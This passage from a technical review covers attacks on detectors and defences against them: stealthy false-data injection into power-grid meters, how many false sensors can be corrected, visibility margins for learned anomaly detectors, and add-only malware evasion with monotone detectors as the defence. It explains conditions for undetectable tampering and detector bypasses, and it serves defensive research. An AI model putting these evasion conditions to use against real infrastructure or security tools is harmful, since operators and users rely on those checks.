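Replacing z with z + Hc adds (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc to the estimate, which is just c. The new residual is therefore

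(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack shifts the estimate by c and leaves the residual unchanged. The same proof works when some meters are more accurate than others. Liu and colleagues call this a false data injection attack. The attacker can make c as large as they like.

For the three meters, Hc = (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂). The entries for any meters outside the attacker's control must be zero.

| Attacker controls | Must be zero | Invisible change |
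|---|---|---|
| meter 1 | c₂ and c₁ + c₂ | none |
| meters 1 and 3 | c₂ | (1, 0, 1) |
| meters 2 and 3 | c₁ | (0, 1, 1) |
| meters 1 and 2 | c₁ + c₂ | (1, −1, 0) |

Multiples of these changes also pass the consistency check. An attacker who controls only meters 1 and 3 can shift the estimate of x₁ but not that of x₂, because meter 2 still determines x₂.

To state the condition for any system, write H_U for the rows of H that belong to the untouched meters. An invisible change exists if H_U c = 0 for some c other than zero, which happens exactly when

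rank(H_U) < n

where n is the number of unknown quantities and the rank is the number of independent rows. In other words, an attacker can make an invisible change exactly when the untouched meters are too few, or too alike, to determine the state by themselves. Meters 2 and 3 together have rank 2, so an attacker who controls only meter 1 can do nothing invisible. Meter 2 alone has rank 1.

If m meters are used to estimate n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters leaves fewer than n untouched and can always introduce an error that the check misses, but far fewer may be enough. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 junctions, 1,122 meters and about 300 unknown quantities, where success is certain only with more than about 820 meters. But each meter responds to just a few nearby quantities, and in most cases an attacker needed only 10 well-chosen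 meters to shift one quantity by a chosen amount without being detected. Four were enough to cause some undetected error.

The attacker must know H, which depends on the equipment in service and changes with maintenance. Many meters are inside protected substations. The proof uses a linear approximation of power flow, which is less accurate for large grids, so a change invisible in the approximation may leave a residual in a more exact model. Experienced operators might also notice that the estimate looks odd.

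However, the threshold has to tolerate some noise, so changes that make the readings slightly inconsistent can still pass. At the junction, with a normal meter error of 0.1 megawatts and the earlier threshold of 3.84, an attacker who controls only meter 1 can add about 0.34 megawatts to its reading without raising an alarm if the other readings happen to be exact. This raises the estimate of x₁ by 0.23 megawatts.

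### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

An alarm alerts the operator that something is wrong but may not identify which sensor to distrust. The readings 7, 4 and 10 have three equally simple explanations: meter 1 is too high and the flows are 6 and 4, meter 2 is too high and the flows are 7 and 3, or meter 3 is too low and the flows are 7 and 4.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that if three sensors measure the same quantity without noise and only one is false, the other two agree, so the majority is right.

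Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the general limit for sensors that report repeatedly on a changing system. The state follows a known linear rule, and the readings have no noise:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t),  y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here e(t) contains only the attacker's changes. The attacker may alter up to q sensors by any amount, and the defender doesn't know which ones. The set of altered sensors stays the same throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review, justifies assuming a fixed set by noting that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state, so an attacker who has one will probably keep it.

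When an attacker can falsify up to q sensors, the defender can recover the true state after T rounds of readings if and only if any two different starting states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two starting states would give different readings on only 2q sensors. The attacker can make half of those sensors report what the other state would produce. The readings then fit either state with q false sensors, so no method can tell which is real.

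*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expressed the same limit in terms of removing sensors. A system is s-sparse observable if the remaining readings still determine the state after any s sensors are removed. The defender can correct s false sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

Detecting false sensor readings requires only half as much redundancy as correcting them. Mishra and colleagues explain the difference through error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Let θ be the largest number for which a system can lose any θ sensors and the remaining sensors still determine its state. The readings for two different states then differ on at least θ + 1 sensors. Changing θ or fewer cannot turn one valid set of readings into another, so the defender can detect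 up to θ false sensors. Correction works only while the readings remain closer to those of the true state than to those of any other, which requires fewer than (θ + 1)/2 false sensors.

| Sensors | Can lose any | False sensors detected | False sensors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| three readings of x | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| five readings of x | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If three sensors measure x and two of them report the same false value, the defender would know that something was wrong, but a majority vote would pick the false value.

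No system can guarantee correction once half its sensors give false readings. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can correct the false readings when fewer than half the sensors give them. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and real systems are often exceptions. For example, if only one sensor in a factory responds to a particular tank, the defender cannot correct a false reading from that sensor, however many other sensors there are.

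The test grid is another exception. An attacker can change the readings of four of its 1,122 meters without the consistency check detecting it, so two states of the grid have readings that differ on only those four meters. If the attacker changes two of the four to match the other state, the readings fit both states equally well. A single round of readings is therefore not guaranteed to be enough to correct even two false ones.

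Repeated readings can help the defender correct false sensors. Suppose three sensors measure only the position of a cart that moves at a constant speed. One round of readings does not show the speed, so the defender cannot recover the full state even without an attack. After two rounds, each sensor alone gives both position and speed, and the defender can correct one false sensor. Waiting longer than n rounds, where n is the number of state variables, does not increase the number of false sensors the defender can correct.

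Even when correction is impossible, the defender may be able to narrow the possibilities. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) report in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that a system with s-sparse observability has a finite number of plausible states when s sensors are false, while a system without it may have infinitely many. At the junction, one false meter leaves the three possibilities listed above, and a controller can choose an action that would be safe in all three without deciding which is true. Listing every plausible state can take too long in systems with many sensors, so Tan and colleagues calculate a cautious bound instead.

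Noise makes this less exact, because the readings of uncompromised sensors also disagree. Mishra and colleagues look for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long period, agree with the estimate made from that group. If k sensors may be compromised, the eventual error is almost no larger than it would be with the least informative group left after removing k sensors, all of them uncompromised. No method can guarantee better, since an attacker could make the k sensors report only zeros. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them compromised, the three uncompromised sensors were the only one of the ten possible groups of three to pass the check. However, the false signals were random, so the simulation was not a hard test of the method.

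### Evidence per unit of harm

Many detectors are neural networks or statistical models with no known matrix H. They also often protect another model, such as one that judges a machine's condition from its sensors. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of an invisible change to these systems in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*. Their attacker wants to cause a wrong decision, whereas the water-plant attackers discussed earlier wanted to hide an existing fault.

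For very small changes, any smooth model behaves almost linearly. Let b list the changes the attacker makes to the sources under their control. J is the matrix of rates at which the detector's residual responds to those changes, and u is the list of rates at which the protected model's output moves in the harmful direction. The visibility margin is the least detector evidence per unit of harm:

Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ over all b with u·b = 1

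The bars measure the size of the residual relative to its normal noise. If some b causes harm while Jb is zero, then Γ = 0 and the detector is "first-order blind", meaning it responds to a small enough change of this kind only through effects that shrink faster than the change itself.

The margin Γ depends on how the protected model uses the three meters. Suppose the detector calculates meter 1 + meter 2 − meter 3, and the attacker controls meters 1 and 3. If the model uses only meter 1, the change (1, 0, 1) harms it without changing the detector's value, so Γ = 0. If the model uses meter 3 minus meter 1, that change has no effect on it, and any attack that moves its input by one unit also moves the detector's value by one unit, so Γ = 1.

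When Γ is above zero, it has a closed form:

Γ = 1 / √(uᵀA⁻¹u),  where A = JᵀΩ⁻¹J

Ω describes the noise in the residual, and a pseudoinverse replaces A⁻¹ if A has no inverse. Suppose the attacker controls two sources and the protected model responds equally to both, so u = (1, 1). Changing source 1 by one unit produces one unit of evidence, while changing source 2 by one unit produces 0.1 units in a separate part of the residual. With Ω equal to the identity matrix, A has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, and Γ = 1/√(1 + 100), or about 0.0995. The attack that produces the least evidence makes 99% of its change through source 2.

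#### A detector that caught most random errors

Chebolu and colleagues tested the margin on recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Four protected models estimated the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. An attacker who controlled a channel could rescale its signal and add a constant to it. One detector, which checked eight combinations of features, flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel and raised false alarms on 3.18% of normal test recordings. But when they paired each task with sets of one to four channels, the detector was first-order blind on 64.7% of the pairs.

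These percentages describe different attackers. The random corruptions affected one channel, whereas about 95% of the possible sets contain three or four channels, which gives the attacker six or eight controls. A detector that checks only a few combinations can't detect every change those controls can make. Versions that checked four combinations or fewer left the attacker an undetectable change on at least 98.9% of the pairs, while a version that checked all 85 left none.

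Even when a consistency check can detect changes on every pair of channels, some changes can still be barely visible. For one pair, a temperature and a vibration sensor, the detection margin differed greatly between tasks with the same detector.

| Task | Visibility margin | Harm from an attack built on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 0.000169 | 0.0008 |
| Pump | 0.00000231 | 0.0185 |
| Valve | 0.000000573 | 0.0794 |
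| Accumulator | 0.000000371 | 0.1301 |

The harm is measured in standardised units of each model's output. Measuring only the detector would have given all four tasks the same score.

#### Why a low margin is not an attack

Chebolu and colleagues proved that the minimum evidence for a small harmful effect Δ is ΓΔ plus an error that shrinks with Δ². The proof assumes that both models are smooth, that Γ is positive and that the size of the attack is proportional to Δ. On a crop dataset, the true minimum evidence for an effect of 0.01 typically differed from the prediction by 5.1%.

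An attacker may be unable to achieve a larger effect in the same way. Suppose that in the two-source example the attacker needs an effect of 5 to change the decision, and the alarm sounds when the evidence exceeds 1. The margin predicts that an attack can achieve this effect with evidence of only 0.5, but that attack changes source 2 by 4.95. If source 2 can change by at most 2, source 1 has to supply the other 3, and the evidence rises to about 3, which sets off the alarm.

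The margin also doesn't account for how close the original input is to the alarm threshold, or how the models curve as the change grows. The researchers therefore counted a failure only when a complete attack changed a correct decision into a falsely reassuring one without setting off an alarm. Across all the hydraulic recordings and attacks combined, the margin was only weakly related to the harm done (rank correlation −0.075).

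The margin was more useful for deciding which cases to inspect first. In ten checks, ranking by the margin found a median of four failures, and a random order found none. The random order was somewhat unlucky, since 94 of the 680 cases were failures and ten random checks should find 1.4 on average. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the protected model responded to the attacker's sources, also found four. The margin's main advantage is therefore that it identifies which harmful changes the detector monitors poorly.

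### A conservation law with few sensors

The power flowing into the junction balances the power flowing out even in unusual conditions, unlike the rules that Nishad and colleagues learned from normal operation. But such a law helps only if there are enough readings to check against it. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a similar law restricts an attacker when most flows have no sensor.

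The data were hourly counts from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. A neural network estimated the flow along 9,842 street segments (counting each direction separately), of which the counters covered 1.18%. The detector compared each new count with the network's prediction. It also checked whether the estimated number of people entering each street junction matched the number leaving, after allowing for people who came from or went into places such as shops and stations.

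The researchers searched for the attack that most distorted the estimated flows without raising an alarm, first against a detector with the conservation check and then against one without it. The attacker knew everything about the system, and both detectors had about the same false alarm rate.

| Counters controlled | Flow misplaced without the law | With the law | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 54% |
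| 20, about a third | 62.8% | about 51% | 19% |

The conservation check also cut the median time to detection from 95 hours to 31 when an attacker controlled five counters and made their false counts consistent with one another, but it increased the network's prediction error by 1.5%.

As with the three-feature detector, these results depend on which changes the rule removes, not on how many. The researchers calculate that the law rules out at most 41% of the independent flow patterns that would leave the honest counters' readings unchanged, and this share is almost the same for one false counter as for 20.

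The law alone allows any increase in a count, because each counter adds together people walking in both directions. Ten extra people could be five more each way, which leaves the numbers balanced at both ends of the street. The detector can still raise an alarm, because the network may estimate different flows. The reduction therefore depends on this network and this check as well as on the law.

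With five false counters, the law reduced the damage by 39% when it used the real connections between streets, but by 9% when the researchers replaced those with links based on distance. They also acknowledge that they searched for attacks with one method and that a stronger one would lower their figures.

The defender can't be sure of correcting a single false counter, because even 58 honest counters and a balance equation for each of the 4,013 junctions can't determine 9,842 unknown flows. A method based on the work of Fawzi and colleagues did poorly here because its guarantee requires the honest sensors to determine all the flows.

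### What an independent measurement adds

A new sensor helps against an invisible change only if it measures something the change alters. Suppose an attacker controls meters 1 and 3 and adds (1, 0, 1) to the readings. A fourth meter that reads x₂ makes no difference, because x₂ hasn't changed. If the fourth meter reads x₁ instead, it still shows 6 when the others imply 7. If its normal error is also 0.1 megawatts, the alarm total rises from 0 to 60, well above the new threshold of 5.99 for a 5% false alarm rate.

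The rank condition also gives the minimum number of meters a defender must protect. If the attacker might control every unprotected meter, the protected ones must determine the state alone, which takes at least n meters. At the junction, any two of the three meters are enough, while the 300-junction test grid would need about 300 of its 1,122. Protecting fewer can still be worthwhile if it protects the quantities that matter most.

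Chebolu and colleagues proved that, for learned detectors, an independent check can never lower the visibility margin. Their crop data had five sources, including rainfall, fertiliser and the area planted. A linear detector could not detect harmful changes in six of the 31 possible sets of sources. A direct check on fertiliser reduced the number of such sets to two, and a further check on the area planted reduced it to zero.

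A higher or unchanged margin doesn't guarantee more alarms, because adding a check usually means resetting the threshold. With three meters at the junction, the threshold is 3.84, so an attack that raises the alarm total to 5 triggers the alarm. If the fourth meter adds nothing to the total for that attack, the total stays at 5, but the threshold is now 5.99 and the alarm isn't triggered.

The new measurement must also reach the detector by a route that the attacker doesn't control. If the fourth meter sends its readings through the same compromised controller as meters 1 and 3, the attacker can add 1 to those readings as well, and the residual returns to zero.

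## Detectors for attackers who can only add

A meter that an attacker on a power grid has not compromised limits the attack, because its readings stay the same whatever the attacker does to the other meters. In malware, the code that steals passwords or encrypts files imposes a similar limit. An attacker can add any amount of harmless material around that code, but removing it would defeat the purpose of the program, so attackers often use add-only attacks.

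Adding features to a file is usually easier than removing them. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) points out that a Windows program file may contain sections that never run, and that a detector can't always tell which ones these are. To remove a feature, the attacker has to find another way to do the same job, which may require the source code. Attackers have also had little reason to remove features. In a survey the paper cites, nine out of ten studies of evading PDF malware detectors used only additions, and the attacks succeeded.

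Spammers do the same when they add words common in ordinary mail. Fleshman and colleagues tested two spam filters against an attacker who knew the weight of every word. Seven added words got every spam message past one filter, and four were enough for the other.

The weakness has also affected a commercial antivirus program. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice of a software flaw, reports that the program classified most known malicious files as safe once an attacker appended certain harmless strings of text to them. The researchers who found the flaw reported that this worked on about 85% of the files they tested, while the company reported 50% in its own tests. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, but the CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy solution, because many machine-learning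 models share the weakness.

### How additions outweigh the evidence

The three-feature detector has weights 3, −1 and −2 and flags any score above 0. The attacker's input scores 4. Suppose the attacker can raise features but not lower them. Raising features 2 and 3 by t each gives a score of

4 − t − 2t = 4 − 3t

so the input evades detection once t reaches 4/3. Feature 1, the evidence against the program, hasn't changed. Stronger evidence would only make the attacker add more. An input that scores 400 evades once t reaches 400/3, or about 133.

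If no feature could change by more than 1, the lowest score the attacker could reach would be 1, and the detector would still flag the input. Therefore, only a limit on the size of each change protects this detector. Malware authors don't face such a limit, because a program can work just as well with thousands of useless items added.

Using more features doesn't stop attackers who can only add content. Fleshman and colleagues tested a linear detector with weights for about 67,000 short byte sequences. Adding the 41 sequences with the most negative weights made the detector miss every malicious file in the test.

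### A score that never falls

A monotone detector is one whose suspicion score never falls when a feature is added or increased. With g as the score, this means that if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then

g(x) ≤ g(x′)

Such a detector resists every add-only attack. Suppose the detector flags x, so that g(x) > 0. An add-only attack produces an x′ in which each feature is at least as high as it was in x, so g(x′) ≥ g(x) > 0 and the detector flags x′ too. This holds however much the attacker adds or knows about the model.

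A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Its constant term, which determines how much evidence is required to raise an alarm, can still be negative. A neural network is monotone if every layer has non-negative weights and applies only non-decreasing functions, because a chain of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing. Fleshman and colleagues obtained such networks by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step.

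### From feature lists to programs

This proof is about feature lists, but attackers change programs. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, connect the two. They write P ≤ₘ P′ if transformations from a set M can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust against M if these transformations never turn a program that it flags into one that it passes:

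if g(φ(P)) > 0 and P ≤ₘ P′, then g(φ(P′)) > 0

Gimenez and colleagues' first proposition is that a detector is robust against M if its score is monotone and no transformation in M lowers any feature. This holds because if P ≤ₘ P′, every feature is at least as high in P′ as in P, so a monotone score can't be lower for P′.

Much of the work therefore goes into finding features that an attacker can't easily lower. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues examined 13 categories of features from an existing detector for Windows programs. They kept eight, some only after changing how the detector records the information.

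| Information | What an attacker could easily do | Feature after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Library that the program uses | load the same library in a different way | 1 if the program loads it in any way |
| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | switch to another packer | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Digital signature | delete the signature | 1 if a particular trusted signer has *not* signed |

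They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can move to another server.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone detector on some set of features. They build these features by ranking programs according to the detector's own score. This works if additions never lower the score, but their definition of robustness concerns only the verdict. An addition could lower a program's score from 5 to 3 and still leave it flagged, so a detector can be robust without having a monotone score.

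The converse holds for the verdict, meaning that a monotone detector can in principle match the verdicts of any robust detector. Given a robust detector, we can define a single new feature that is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. Robustness means that no transformation in M can turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature never falls, and a detector that reports it is monotone. But constructing the feature requires a robust detector to begin with, so this argument doesn't give a way to find a good one.

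### What monotone detectors give up

A monotone detector can't treat a feature as evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a malicious program has the feature counts (2, 1, 1) and a harmless one has (2, 6, 4). With an added constant of 1, the three-feature detector gives the malicious program a score of 4 and the harmless one a score of 6 − 6 − 8 + 1 = −7, so it separates them correctly. No monotone detector can do this, because the harmless program's counts are all at least as high as the malicious program's, and any monotone detector that flags the malicious program must therefore flag the harmless one too.

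Incer and colleagues compared an ordinary detector with their monotone one on more than a million Windows programs from 2011 to 2014. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and the monotone one caught 61.9%. They called this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Part of the loss came from dropping features, since the ordinary detector had about 200,000 and the monotone one about 100,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monotonicity.

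Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much malware contains such additions. If a fraction q of malware uses them and they always defeat the ordinary detector, that detector catches 74.6 × (1 − q) percent. The monotone detector catches more once q exceeds 12.7/74.6, or about 17%.

Combining the two models works better still. Incer and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm if either the ordinary or the monotone model does, and made both less sensitive to keep the combined false alarm rate at about 1%. It caught 73% of malware, compared with 74% for the ordinary detector in the same test. The monotone model caught 56 of those 73 percentage points, so additions could hide at most the other 17. By the same calculation as before, the combination is better than the ordinary detector once q exceeds about 2%.

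Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, running monotone models alongside ordinary ones. The monotone models catch less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocked files contained deliberate additions.

In other early tests, the restriction's effect on accuracy varied widely. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tested an Android detector that could be fooled by additions to 96.7% of malicious apps. With non-negative weights, additions fooled it for none of them. The detector missed 6.29% of unaltered malware with or without the restriction, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.21% to 0.75%. When Fleshman and colleagues applied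 the restriction to their spam filters, accuracy on unaltered mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% for one and from 99.7% to 93.6% for the other.

### MalSets

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduced this drawback for Android apps with a detector called MalSets. In an ordinary detector, each feature in an app contributes its own weight or, in a neural network, its own list of weights. The model first adds these contributions together, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones.

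Most Android detectors also use a fixed list of features chosen during training. In the data that Herzog and colleagues used, a list of 10,000 covered only about 27% of a typical app's features during the test period. A monotone detector suffers more from this than an ordinary one, because it can tell malware from a harmless app only by features that the harmless app lacks. MalSets therefore uses every feature:

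1. Standard software extracts the app's features as short pieces of text, such as the name of the permission to send text messages.
2. A general-purpose text encoder turns each piece of text into 3,072 numbers, and a small trained network reduces these to 200. Each feature goes through this step separately, so an addition doesn't affect the numbers for the features already there.
3. For each of the 200 coordinates, the detector keeps the highest value among all the app's features.
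4. The final stage multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up, with a constant, to give the score.

Adding a feature can't lower any of the maxima, and with non-negative weights, higher maxima can't produce a lower score. The weights in step 2 can be negative without affecting the proof. The text encoder also accepts features that first appear after training, which a fixed list would leave out.

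A small example shows why both the maximum and the non-negative weights matter. Suppose step 2 encodes each feature as two numbers, which can be negative. A malicious app has two features, encoded as (5, 1) and (2, 0). The attacker adds two harmless features, each encoded as (−4, 3).

| Features combined by | Before | After | Score = first + second | Score = first − second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
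| Sum | (7, 1) | (−1, 7) | 8 → 6 | 6 → −8 |
| Maximum | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | 6 → 8 | 4 → 2 |

If the detector takes a sum, the additions cancel the evidence in the first coordinate, so the score falls even though both weights in the first formula are positive. If it takes a maximum, the additions can't cancel that evidence, but the score still falls if the final stage subtracts the second coordinate. Only the maximum followed by non-negative weights keeps the score from falling.

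The network in step 2 of MalSets replaces negative outputs with zero, so outputs can't cancel each other when summed. A version that used a sum and a monotone final stage therefore also resisted every attack. Using the maximum instead still improved detection, because many weak signs can sum to a high score, which makes a large harmless app harder to distinguish from a malicious one.

#### Results with and without an attacker

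Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malware. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024.

In tests, five families of attack failed to hide any malicious app that MalSets had detected. Each attack could add at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Two families added randomly chosen pieces, with or without knowledge of the features. Two others used the detector's scores to choose the pieces, and the last used full knowledge of the model.

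The table gives each detector's F1 score out of 100 and the average share of detected malware that the attack with full knowledge hid.

| Detector | F1 without an attack | Detected malware hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 100% |
| The same network with non-negative weights | 13.1 | 0% |
| Ordinary decision trees | 38.1 | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone final stage | 48.1 | 96.5% |
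| MalSets with a sum instead of a maximum | 36.3 | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets kept its F1 score of 38.4 under attack. Its monotone final stage lowered its score by about a fifth compared with the same design without one, whereas non-negative weights lowered the ordinary neural network's score by almost two thirds. MalSets's larger set of features seems to be part of the reason for its smaller drop. Herzog and colleagues calculate that 32% of malware had no feature on the fixed list to set it apart from some harmless app, compared with 3% when they used all the features.

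An F1 of 38.4 is still low. A detector would get that score if it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its alarms were correct. The attacks couldn't hide malware that MalSets had detected, but MalSets missed a lot of unaltered malware.

MalSets' zero evasion rate follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly checks that the software does what the proof assumes. The researchers calculated the attacks' effects from features recorded in advance and didn't build and run the altered apps, so the ordinary detectors' evasion rates may include apps that wouldn't work. This doesn't weaken the result for MalSets, because the proof covers any combination of added features.

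MalSets had a smaller advantage in another experiment, where the other detectors could learn from the attacks because the apps that analysts labelled each month could include altered malware. The version without the monotone final stage had an F1 of 36.7 against an attacker who stopped as soon as an app evaded detection, and 30.3 against one who kept adding until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4 in both cases.

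### When an addition removes evidence

All these proofs assume that an addition never lowers a feature. Fleshman and colleagues found an exception in a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They gave it non-negative weights and expected no evasion, but 0.6% of files evaded detection when the attacker appended a section. The network required inputs of a fixed length, so the software padded short files with a special value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to count padding as weak evidence of malware. The appended section replaced some of the padding and thus removed some of that evidence.

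These files got through even when the added bytes were random, so the attacker didn't need to choose them carefully. Fleshman and colleagues suggest designing the detector so that padding doesn't help the attacker.

The same kind of network did much worse in tests by Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021, *Mal2GCN*). They inserted harmless-looking code into a malicious program's source code to make 2,000 variants, and 99.92% of these evaded the network despite its non-negative weights. The network first converts each byte into eight numbers, and a byte with a higher value doesn't necessarily get higher numbers, so non-negative weights in the later layers don't make the whole network monotone. All the variants came from one program, so the figure may not hold for other malware, but it shows that non-negative weights alone don't guarantee that a detector will withstand added code.

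Kargarnovin and colleagues' own detector, Mal2GCN, caught all 2,000 variants. It represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another, calculates a list of numbers for each function and averages the lists. Non-negative weights lowered its accuracy on unaltered programs only from 97.4% to 96.4%. Their guarantee covers code added inside existing functions, but an average can fall when the attacker adds a new function. If two functions have values of 6 and 2, the average is 4. Adding a function with a value of 0 lowers the average to about 2.7 but leaves the maximum at 6.

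Proportions cause the same problem. If 30 of the 100 characters in a program's text are of a suspicious kind, an attacker can halve their share from 30% to 15% by adding 100 characters of other kinds. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes such proportions.

Gimenez and colleagues tested what this does to a monotone network. They ran eight attacks, some not limited to additions, on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. The table shows how many programs stayed detected under all eight attacks, and how often each detector scored a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

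| Network and features | Malicious program scores higher | Programs never hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone, EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone, learned combinations of EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary, 40 hand-picked features | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone, 40 hand-picked features | 69.0% | 100% |

On the EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. On the 40 features that the researchers chose because an attacker would find them hard to lower, no attack evaded either network. Only the monotone network's result comes with a proof, which holds as long as the attacker can't lower those features. The ordinary network's result shows only that eight attacks failed within a limit of one minute each.

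### Swapping, hiding and removing

The learned combinations in the table address changes that replace one feature with another. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one. The count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1. If their weights are 3 and 1, the score falls by 2, even though neither weight is negative. But the total number of calls to the two functions hasn't changed, so a detector that uses only the total gives the same score.

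Gimenez and colleagues' third proposition generalises this example. Suppose the attacker's transformations can change the features by only a finite number of known amounts δ. The defender looks for a linear map L, which forms weighted sums of the features, such that

L(δ) ≥ 0 for every δ

and puts a monotone network after it. Any sequence of transformations changes the features by a sum of these δs. Because L is linear, it turns that sum into a sum of non-negative terms, so none of the new features can fall.

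In the experiments, L was learned from 1,033 examples of attacks, so it might not cover a transformation missing from those examples. The proposition also requires each transformation to have the same effects on every program, or at least a fixed set of possible effects. A feature that is a proportion doesn't satisfy this, because the effect on it of adding 100 characters depends on how many were already there.

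Obfuscation, which disguises a program's contents without changing what it does, can hide many features at once. Incer and colleagues treat the use of a packer as something an attacker can add but would not want to give up. However, packing also hides other features from a detector that reads only the file. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their tests and suggest running the program and recording what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, from 2018, describes monotone models for such records. Each new line can only raise the suspicion score, so a program can't lower its score by also doing harmless things. But Gimenez and colleagues point out that malware may check whether it is being monitored. If it then stays inactive, the suspicious lines never appear in the record.

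An attacker may also obtain something that the defender assumed they could not. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not get a trusted signature, but Microsoft reports that some attackers impersonated real businesses and persuaded certificate authorities to issue them trusted certificates. It also reports that the LockerGoga ransomware carried valid signatures. Such signatures would defeat a detector that treats every valid certificate as evidence that a program is harmless. Incer and colleagues use a stricter rule, which accepts only well-known signers who had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Microsoft's monotone models do not use certificates.

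Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or disguise features, but test neither. An attacker with the source code can also write a new program that does the same job with different features. Proofs about additions don't cover that program, because it need not contain the features of any program the detector has already caught. Detectors can also miss new malware that nobody designed to defeat them. Incer and colleagues' monotone detector, trained on data up to March 2013, caught 57% of the malware that appeared immediately afterwards but 44% of the malware from June 2014. Its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 68% to 47% over the same period.

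## Training and certifying against approximate attacks

A monotone detector resists additions because of how its score works. Most detectors have no such protection, and the usual way to harden them is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model, gives the resulting inputs their correct labels and trains on them. In its standard form, the defender looks for model parameters θ that solve

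minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here L is the loss and S(x) is the set of inputs that the attack may make from x. The inner maximum is the worst attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For images, S(x) usually contains everything within ε of x. For malware, it should be the attacker's action space, but searching that space is slow, so researchers often train on a substitute that is easier to search.

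### When training covers the wrong changes

Each point on a sheet of paper can represent a possible input, with a dot marking one malicious program. A solid line surrounds everything a real attacker could make from that program. A dashed line surrounds S(x), the inputs that training covers.

If S(x) is too large, the dashed line encloses the solid one. A detector that flags everything inside the dashed line will flag every real attack. But some harmless programs may lie between the two lines, and training teaches the detector to flag those too. The detector may also fail to learn such a large region, and its remaining errors could fall inside the solid line.

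If S(x) is too small, the dashed line closely surrounds the dot and lies well inside the solid line. The detector learns to flag everything within the dashed line, so the attacker chooses a point outside it.

S(x) can also overlap only partly with what the attacker can really do. For the three-feature detector, an L∞ limit of 1 lets the attack remove items that the malicious program needs, but doesn't let it make the four harmless additions that evade detection. Training then covers changes that are useless to the attacker and misses some that work. This matters less if the detector's weak spots all lie in the overlap.

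### Features the malware cannot do without

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared real and substitute attacks on four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, examine a file's structure. Each of their features records whether a particular path exists in the file's tree of objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One version uses the numbers themselves, and the other records only whether each number is zero.

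The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in PDF files. It uses a genetic search guided by the detector's score and runs the variants in an isolated environment to check that they still do harm. The substitute attack edits the list of features directly, minimizing the detector's score plus a penalty for moving far from the original.

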